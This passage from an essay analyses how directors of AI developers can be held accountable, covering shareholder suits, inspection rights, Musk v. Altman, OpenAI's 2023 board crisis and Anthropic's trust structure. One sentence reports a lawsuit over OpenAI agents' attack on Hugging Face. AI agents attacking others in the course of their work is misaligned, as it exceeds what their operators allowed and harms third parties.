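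Two suits filed in California federal courts in 2026 could produce a ruling on AI, though no judge has tested their allegations. Both concern how companies trained their models, not how dangerous the models are. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes an August claim that Apple's leaders knowingly used copyrighted material as part of an unlawful business strategy. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a similar November suit against Alphabet's leaders, which also alleges that the company illegally collected people's voiceprints. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reported that the plaintiff wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of its compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

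Both plaintiffs rely on the idea in *Massey* that directors may not build a business on breaking the law. They will have difficulty proving that the directors did so "knowingly". The law is still partly unsettled on whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, and Zurn wrote that judges do not infer bad faith from hindsight when a director honestly believed her conduct was legal. The voiceprint claim may be stronger on this point, because the Illinois statute behind it expressly requires written notice and consent.

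The oversight claims that succeed in other industries also tend to involve unlawful conduct. In a case against the real estate company eXp, the Court of Chancery held that directors and senior officers could be liable for failing to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). The court also let claims against Regions Bank's directors proceed after the bank agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers, as Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* reports. Even strong claims rarely reach a final judgment. Meta's directors and officers settled an $8 billion claim in July 2025, on the second day of what was perhaps the first oversight trial involving a public company's directors,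 according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, wants judges to do more, and in Fortune he proposed a "social business judgment standard" for AI safety. A developer would have to set its safety policies through a documented process with expert advice and stated reasons, make senior officers responsible for carrying them out, and report audits to an independent board committee. Judges would review whether the developer had met these requirements, but would not decide what AI should be allowed to do.

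The proposal makes good use of judges' abilities and would improve on present law, under which a board can win in court without showing that it gave any reasons for accepting a danger to the public. But a developer could follow every step and still release a model that leaves its shareholders richer and the world worse off. Preventing that would require a rule about which risks are unacceptable. And if exculpation applied to the new standard as it does to the duty of care, directors who carelessly skipped the process would still owe no damages.

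## Who can take the directors to court

Gadinis's standard, like any other, would change little unless somebody could sue under it. Most people an AI developer might hurt cannot sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Shareholders can, creditors occasionally can, and at a charity the attorney general and a few others can.

### Getting past the board

A company's board normally decides whether the company will sue, even over harm that its own directors caused. Under the demand requirement, a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must therefore first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless. Few shareholders choose to ask, because asking concedes that the board can judge the matter impartially, and the business judgment rule then protects the board's refusal.

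Delaware judges decide whether asking the board to sue would be pointless by assessing each director under a test that the state's Supreme Court set out in a 2021 case about Facebook. A director cannot judge the matter impartially if she gained a material personal benefit from the misconduct, if she faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or if she lacks independence from someone in either position. The suit can go ahead if this is true of at least half the board. The shareholder has to plead specific facts about each director before her lawyers can question anyone under oath.

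If five of the nine directors in the earlier example owned large stakes in the robotics company, a shareholder could probably sue. If all nine had instead approved the release without reading the test results, exculpation would mean that none of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability, so the board would keep control of the claim. A shareholder with an oversight claim needs specific facts that suggest bad faith.

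A PBC's directors are even better protected, because a failure to balance does not normally count as bad faith. If the company has an exculpation clause, most derivative suits over the balance would therefore probably fail at this stage. A stockholder might avoid the demand requirement by suing in her own name for an order blocking a decision. The PBC statute mentions such individual suits, but she would have to persuade the judge that the harm was to her and not only to the company.

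The plaintiff in a derivative suit must also have owned shares when the misconduct happened and must keep them until the case ends. Massey's shareholders lost their claims when the company's sale closed. A safety group that buys shares after an accident is too late to sue over the decisions that led to it.

### What a shareholder may read first

Specific facts are hard to find from outside the company, so shareholders usually ask to inspect its records before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives them this right if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. The section used to cover the shareholder list and a vague category of "other books and records". Judges interpreted that phrase to include letters and memoranda among officers and directors, according to Mondaq.

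Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the amended section defines "books and records" and limits some categories to the past three years. A shareholder can still get the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received for their decisions, and directors' independence questionnaires. If the company has no minutes, a judge can order other records in their place. To get anything else, such as emails, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" with "clear and convincing evidence", which Mondaq calls a high standard.

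Among those who might face safety claims, SB 21 does most to protect officers who keep bad news from directors. If a developer's chief scientist hid a failed test from the board, the proof is likely to be in messages between researchers and executives, which are now much harder for a shareholder to get. A shareholder can still obtain board minutes, and minutes that never mention safety are good evidence that the board had no monitoring system.

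Companies also gained some control over how shareholders use the records. They may redact information unrelated to the shareholder's purpose and treat everything they hand over as part of any later complaint (Cooley, 2025). If a shareholder quotes an alarming sentence from a committee's minutes, the company can point the judge to a later passage where the committee ordered a fix. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) predicts that this will help companies defeat oversight claims. The rule is reasonable because an isolated quotation can mislead, but shareholders still can't see the emails that might contradict the minutes.

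The courts have said little so far about the new limits. In *Moran v. Unation*, decided in December 2025, a company's former chief executive and largest stockholder asked for 12 categories of records after the company offered new shares at half the price he had paid. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the company's chairman refused and threatened to sue him. The company then failed to appear in court, and he won by default. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) treats *Moran* as the first ruling on the new text, although another judicial officer of the same court had applied it two weeks earlier to a stockholder who wanted to value her shares. Neither case tested how much a shareholder can learn about a safety failure from a company that contests the request in court.

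Judges have been fairly generous to shareholders on other points. The Harvard forum describes "proper purpose" as still a low bar and cites a July 2025 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived a request that a lower court had dismissed. The same court later split 3–2 over whether judges may consider evidence that appears after a shareholder makes her request. The lawyer Barnard thinks the result adds some flexibility in high-profile situations where facts are still emerging, as they often would be after an AI accident.

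A court may also turn away a shareholder who cares more about the mission than about her investment. In 1969 Charles Pillsbury bought 100 shares of Honeywell because he wanted it to stop making fragmentation bombs for the Vietnam War, and he asked for its shareholder list and its records on weapons. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to make Honeywell hand them over, reasoning that he had no real interest in the company's economic welfare. A court should decide differently at a PBC, because its stockholders have invested in a company whose directors must pursue a public benefit.

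### What it costs to enforce the balance

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, one share is enough to bring a derivative suit. The online law textbook Open Casebook points out that PBCs have a higher threshold. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs may sue to enforce the duty to balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

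OpenAI is not listed. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put its value at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so a 2% stake would cost about $25 billion. Anthropic's threshold would have been about $30 billion just before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two percent was then worth $35 billion, but listing had reduced the requirement to $2 million, or about 20,600 shares. About 2,060 people with ten shares each could meet it together.

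Texas has allowed a much higher barrier since 2025. A listed Texas corporation may set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing any derivative suit, including one over a failure of oversight. SpaceX is a Texas corporation worth about $1.95 trillion, so if it has set the minimum at 3%, a plaintiff needs about $58.5 billion of stock.

| Company | Type of suit | Minimum holding | Approximate value |
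|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Any derivative suit | One share | Price of one share |
| OpenAI Group | Failure to balance | 2% | $25 billion |
| Anthropic, just before listing | Failure to balance | 2% | $30 billion |
| Anthropic, after listing | Failure to balance | $2 million of stock | $2 million |
| SpaceX, if it uses the Texas maximum | Any derivative suit | 3% | $58.5 billion |

Section 367 applies only to suits over the directors' duty to balance, so one share should be enough to bring an oversight claim at Anthropic or OpenAI. It is less clear whether the section covers OpenAI's safety clause. A stockholder could argue that she was enforcing a ban on considering profit rather than a duty to balance. OpenAI could reply that the clause begins by mentioning "the appropriate balance". If the stockholder is right, the clause is much easier to enforce than the rest of OpenAI's public benefit.

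Meeting the threshold doesn't give an investor a reason to sue. If a release would add $20 billion to Anthropic's value, a stockholder with a $2 million holding who persuaded a judge to block it for humanity's sake would give up a gain of about $23,000, and her legal costs could be many times larger. A Delaware judge can make the company pay her lawyers, but only if the suit succeeds and achieves something valuable. The duty to balance also covers stockholders' financial interests, so the same investor could instead sue the directors for being too cautious.

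Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier. The stockholders in the 2026 *Drakes Landing* case wanted a better price for the company. The plaintiffs most likely to sue over the mission are stockholders who don't mainly want money, such as a charitable foundation or an employee who became rich when the company listed and is willing to sue her employer.

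The OpenAI Foundation is a stockholder of this kind in OpenAI, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so to bring a suit they would have to decide to sue themselves.

### Creditors, victims and everyone else

People who own no shares in a public benefit corporation can't enforce its directors' duty to balance interests. Someone injured by a model can sometimes sue a director who personally took part in the wrong, as well as the company, but can't sue the director for disloyalty to humanity.

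Insolvency is an exception that could matter after a catastrophe. In the *Gheewalla* case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent corporation may bring derivative suits against its directors. If a developer worth $900 billion owed its victims $10 trillion, those who had won judgments would be creditors, and they could sue the directors in this way for ignoring warnings. In practice, a bankruptcy trustee would usually take over the claim. Any money recovered would go to the company and then to its creditors.

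### Attorneys general and charities

Because the people a charity helps usually can't sue, the attorney general is the main enforcer of its directors' duties. An attorney general can investigate, ask a judge to stop a transaction, recover misspent assets or seek a director's removal, and doesn't need an ownership stake or the board's permission to do so. Having one main enforcer also keeps charities from spending their money defending lawsuits from everyone who dislikes their choices.

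Not For Private Gain warned that this authority covers OpenAI's nonprofit board but does not, by itself, cover the PBC's board. The attorneys general could sue the nonprofit's directors for failing to use their powers over the PBC. They could not sue the PBC's directors merely for striking the wrong balance, though the terms they agreed with OpenAI in 2025 give them some additional rights. Anthropic has no controlling charity through which an attorney general could act.

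California also allows a charity's directors and officers, and people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, to sue over a breach of charitable trust. The state's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has already sued may continue after losing her seat. Otherwise, a board could end the case by replacing her. A director of the OpenAI Foundation who lost a vote over a dangerous release might rely on these rules, but the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and a judge might decide that Delaware law applies.

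Other private parties need the attorney general's permission to sue. The private plaintiff, called a relator, normally pays for the case, while the attorney general keeps control of it. This arrangement can make up for a shortage of staff in the attorney general's office but not for a lack of political will, because the attorney general may refuse permission.

Tallarita, the law professor who studied stakeholder promises with Bebchuk, calls attorneys general "too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit organizations". They oversee thousands of charities besides OpenAI's, and few of their lawyers can judge whether a test of a model's biological capabilities was adequate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected and may hesitate to antagonize a large employer, and Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there. Elections can also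 push attorneys general to act after a frightening accident, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But outsiders can't count on a suit, because judges will rarely order an attorney general to bring one.

### Musk v. Altman

Donors usually can't sue a charity for changing direction, but Elon Musk argued that he could sue OpenAI. He had given it $38 million in its early years and said he did so on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He left the board in 2018, after the founders disagreed about who would control a planned for-profit arm, and launched a competing developer, xAI, in 2023. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August.

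The federal case depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use property for a particular charitable purpose. If they had not, he had no standing to sue (Fortune, 2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor in Delaware, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract has no more control over a charity's choices than a parent has over a grown child's career.

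In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because she thought whether a trust existed was a "toss-up". According to Local News Matters, she also agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial.

OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that no important facts were in dispute and that it should win on every remaining claim. She refused in January 2026. OpenAI had pointed out that Musk gave his money through an intermediary, but she held that he still had standing, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. She also let him pursue a claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders breach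 their fiduciary duties, but dismissed a claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026).

Days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. Two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained, Fortune (2026) reported. They were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit as much as $150 billion. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

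The trial began in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions. They said he had supported a for-profit arm as long as he could control it, and sued only after OpenAI succeeded and he had a competing company.

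The jury never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed in August 2024, so the important question was what he knew, or should have known, before August 2021. OpenAI said that the three-year period had begun by 2019, when it created its for-profit subsidiary. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide this question herself because it depended on disputed facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

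On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have disagreed. She accepted the finding at once, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports the judge's warning that an appeal could be difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

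According to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached one, or whether they enriched themselves at the charity's expense. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the result "substantive". The jurors did reject Musk's account of when he learned what had happened, but their verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept to its mission.

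The time limit on suing makes a gradual change hard to challenge. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company worth more than a trillion dollars in a series of steps, many of which looked defensible at the time. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to prove a breach, but may run out of time by waiting for better evidence. Very few people could sue on the grounds Musk used, either. He relied on his own gifts and the terms he said he had attached to them, so someone who gave OpenAI nothing could not have made the same argument, however much she stood to lose from its technology.

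### Whether more people should be able to sue

In 2024, Tallarita drew lessons from the weaknesses of Musk's first lawsuit, in which Musk tried to enforce a vague "founding agreement" with little information about what went on inside OpenAI. A more detailed contract could have banned particular transactions, but no contract can specify whom to hire as chief executive or how to balance safety against revenue in a situation nobody has foreseen, so the board has to keep discretion over those decisions. Tallarita concludes that a promise of safety is credible only if outsiders have the power to enforce it and a strong incentive to do so.

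Tallarita borrows the idea from James Madison, who wanted ambition to "counteract ambition" in government. Companies already use money to motivate outsiders to monitor profit, and Tallarita wants them to invent something similar for safety. He admits that the problem may have no solution, and he proposes no particular instrument.

His proposal on disclosure is more definite. AI developers should publish the same information as listed companies, including their ownership, executive pay, financial statements, major contracts and dealings with insiders. Anthropic now has to disclose much of this because it is listed. The information would help an outsider discover that a director had a stake in a customer, but not that a model had failed a safety test. For that, developers would also have to publish test results and reports of serious incidents.

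Lawsuits can produce disclosure too. Musk lost, but his case produced the public testimony about the OpenAI safety committee's two requests for delays.

The main objection to letting more people sue is that competitors would take advantage. Savitt called Musk's case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and a win for Musk could have broken up xAI's strongest rival. xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing its trade secrets, a claim a judge dismissed in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If anyone could sue over a duty to humanity, a competitor could challenge every release, demand confidential documents, make safety staff spend their time preparing testimony, and offer to settle if the developer delayed the release.

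A competitor's accusation can be true even if its motive is bad. Competitors understand the technology, can afford the lawyers and want to find a rival's mistakes. Madison hoped to use this kind of ambition to check power. Competitors' interests differ from the public's mainly in the remedy they would accept. A competitor gains from any delay, even one that makes nobody safer, and it may not want a ruling that would also bind its own directors.

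The objection is therefore strong against a general right to sue over humanity's benefit, but much weaker against a narrow right given to a plaintiff chosen in advance. A developer could sign a contract with a testing organization that has no stake in any AI company. The contract would require the developer to hand over each new model for testing before release, and would let the organization ask a judge to stop the release if the developer refused. The organization could sue without owning shares, and the judge would not have to decide what benefits humanity.

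## Who appoints and removes the fiduciaries

Anyone who sues a director has to prove that she breached a duty, but shareholders can usually replace her without proving anything. They can vote for somebody else at the next election because they disliked one of her decisions, and no judge will ask whether the decision was lawful. If a PBC's directors refused the release that would have earned shareholders $20 billion, the statute would probably protect the directors from damages, but shareholders could still vote them out.

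Anthropic created its trust partly because, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, public benefit corporation status alone does not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people whom outside investors did not elect now choose most or all of the directors. Fried and Reiter call these people "mission guardians." OpenAI's guardians made their boldest use of this kind of power in November 2023, and most of them lost their board seats within a week.

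### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board was highly independent of investors. Its members chose their own successors, and their only duty appears to have been to pursue the nonprofit's mission. They fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, although Microsoft owned 49% of it. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

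At noon on November 17, all the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Legally, the director had the better argument, because the mission was to benefit humanity and OpenAI's Charter provided for circumstances in which the company would stop competing and help another project.

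The board held out for two more days and appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman. On November 22 the board gave in and reinstated Altman. Every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

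OpenAI's board had to reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed because the company was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. No investor vote or court ruling forced the reversal. The right to dismiss a chief executive is hard to use when nine in ten employees will leave with him. The directors also weakened their position by surprising their largest investor and giving the public a single vague reason. They might have prevailed if they had had a permanent successor ready and given employees a fuller explanation.

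### Was it about safety?

Press reports collected by Fried and Reiter suggest that safety played some part in Altman's removal. Some directors thought he was commercializing products too quickly and too secretively, and the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. However, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

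These explanations can be reconciled. The board complained that Altman's lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", and one of those responsibilities was to ensure that AGI was safe. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, even if no particular model worries them.

The board did not present the dismissal as a decision to stop a dangerous model, and it published no test results for employees to examine. The crisis is therefore good evidence that staff and business partners can defeat a board with full legal control, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board blocked a release and could show why.

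### Guardians who do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because a developer needs investors' money, large business partners, its founders and employees who own its stock, and guardians will tend to give way to them. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can replace ordinary directors and pay them in shares. Guardians do not answer to investors, and a company cannot design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. Guardians might therefore both harm investors and set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

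The paper's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board on which nine of 11 directors would choose their own colleagues and successors. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could stop uses of the trademark that they reasonably considered inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

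For about 20 years, Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. Then, in May 2021, the directors decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, Zinger sued, and Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories it controls, which allowed him to continue the West Bank sales that the directors had tried to end.

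Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If the changes stand, the independent directors' right to choose their own successors protected them much less than it seemed to, because Magnum could rewrite the eligibility rules.

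Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman stayed, most of the guardians left, and the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later started competing companies.

The paper contrasts these failures with two companies that have outside investors and a controlling owner with a mission. The Hershey Trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. The paper argues that severe conflict is unlikely at these companies because the owners' missions fit well with investors' interests. For example, the Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, so a more profitable chocolate company means more money for the school. The directors of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, by contrast, had missions that could require their companies to give up business.

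By this reasoning, the OpenAI Foundation now has both kinds of mission. Its grants depend on the value of its stake in OpenAI, as the Milton Hershey School's budget depends on Hershey, while its duty to humanity may require it to stop a profitable release. The stake makes the Foundation less likely to ruin the company, but also more inclined to favor quick releases.

### How strong the evidence is

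Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start, and two of them had a crisis. Three companies are too few to estimate the failure rate of such arrangements. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 99%. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter claim only that investors would be unwise to ignore the record, not that guardians always fail.

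The Ben & Jerry's case is less one-sided than "double trouble" implies. Unilever published disappointing financial results around the time of the announcement, so the boycott cannot explain the whole fall in its shares. The directors also had some successes. By their account, their objections saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. In a later settlement they won a promise from Unilever to buy Palestinian almonds, and $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, although they soon sued again over whether Unilever had kept its word. They clearly failed in their aim of stopping the sales, but it is an exaggeration to say that they defeated their mission as a whole. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

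The paper argues that OpenAI's guardians caused double trouble whatever their motives. But if they dismissed Altman because they could not trust him, they did what boards elected by shareholders also do. The fault may then have been poor preparation rather than excessive devotion to a mission. Whether the crisis made OpenAI less safe is also uncertain. Some cautious researchers left, but the attorneys general later secured the safety committee's power to stop releases.

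In both cases, the guardians tried to use authority that depended on people they did not control. Unilever could sell the Israeli business without the guardians, and OpenAI's staff could resign. The cases suggest a narrower lesson than the paper's: guardians should find out who can leave, pay or change the rules before they start a fight.

The paper also argues, independently of these cases, that if only one or two developers have guardians, competitors will take the profitable opportunities the guardians refuse, so the public gains little. This is convincing for a product that a competitor can launch a month later, but less so when the company with guardians is the only one with a particularly dangerous model, because even a short delay gives others time to prepare.

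### The votes at Anthropic

Investors bought Anthropic's stock, both in its public offering and privately, even though none of them got enough votes to choose a single director. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each had closed. Existing stockholders sold about $2 billion of the roughly $93.5 billion in stock, and the company sold the rest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the company sold another $26 billion privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies.

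The company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
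| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares, but both hold Class N. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

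The founders' control does not depend on how much stock they own. Each had about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

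After that, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An investor who had bought most of the Class A shares would then need more than one election to replace the directors elected by the general vote. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The directors the trust has chosen include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whose appointment Anthropic announced. But the trust's majority, four of seven seats, is less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that filling one of the four requires additional approval, so the trust can freely choose only three directors. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was also vacant, which left three directors it had chosen and three it had not. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide by a pseudonymous writer, points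 out that under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms that their colleagues can renew indefinitely. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, four of the five positions were filled. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

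Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' main job is to pick directors, so they don't need to evaluate models themselves. But someone overseeing the managers has to understand model tests well enough to notice when the managers are wrong, and trustees without that knowledge may struggle to recognize a director who has it.

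Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", while the trust provides financially disinterested oversight. Frazier, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance so far, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees reluctant to oppose the people who picked them.

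### Who can overrule or end the trust

Older accounts of Anthropic describe a way for stockholders to get rid of the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) listed three routes for amending the arrangement. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders. They could also agree to one with the directors, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees, and the required majority would increase over time. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe.

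The failsafe worried people who wanted a strong trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter called the failsafe a "kill switch" and thought it might explain why Anthropic had avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. In their view, it protects investors from reckless guardians but also makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

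After the listing, we can no longer say that outside investors could end the trust on their own. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, which fits this reading. Even if a supermajority of stockholders can still end the trust, outsiders would need the founders' votes to reach it if it is counted by general voting power, because everyone else has only 49.9% of that vote.

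The power to overrule the trust is separate from the power to change its share. The certificate of incorporation gives the Class T share its right to elect directors, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing had no provision for overriding the trust. Converting its share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any way of ending the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

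An earlier certificate also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to the trust's provisions, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of seven, that would mean six votes, at least three of them from directors the trust had elected. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the listed company's structure still requires substantial agreement from several parties.

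If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on public benefit. But PBC law gives a board wide discretion in how it meets that duty, so a new holder could change the company's direction by choosing directors who would strike a different balance.

The founders and employees are better judges of the trust's decisions than a mutual fund would be, because they know the technology. Delaying a model's release would also affect their work and wealth most. OpenAI's employees played a similar role in 2023, but they had no vote and had to threaten to leave. A formal vote is an improvement if it gives the trustees time to explain a decision before anyone overrules it. It also means the trust can keep a valuable model off the market only as long as the founders, or enough employees, tolerate the decision.

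Suppliers also have influence. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. Supplier contracts determine when the company can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so its directors could afford a delay in the near term. But its commitments total about $900 billion, and directors who needed to raise more money to meet them would have to care what investors thought, whoever appointed them.

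### To whom the trustees answer

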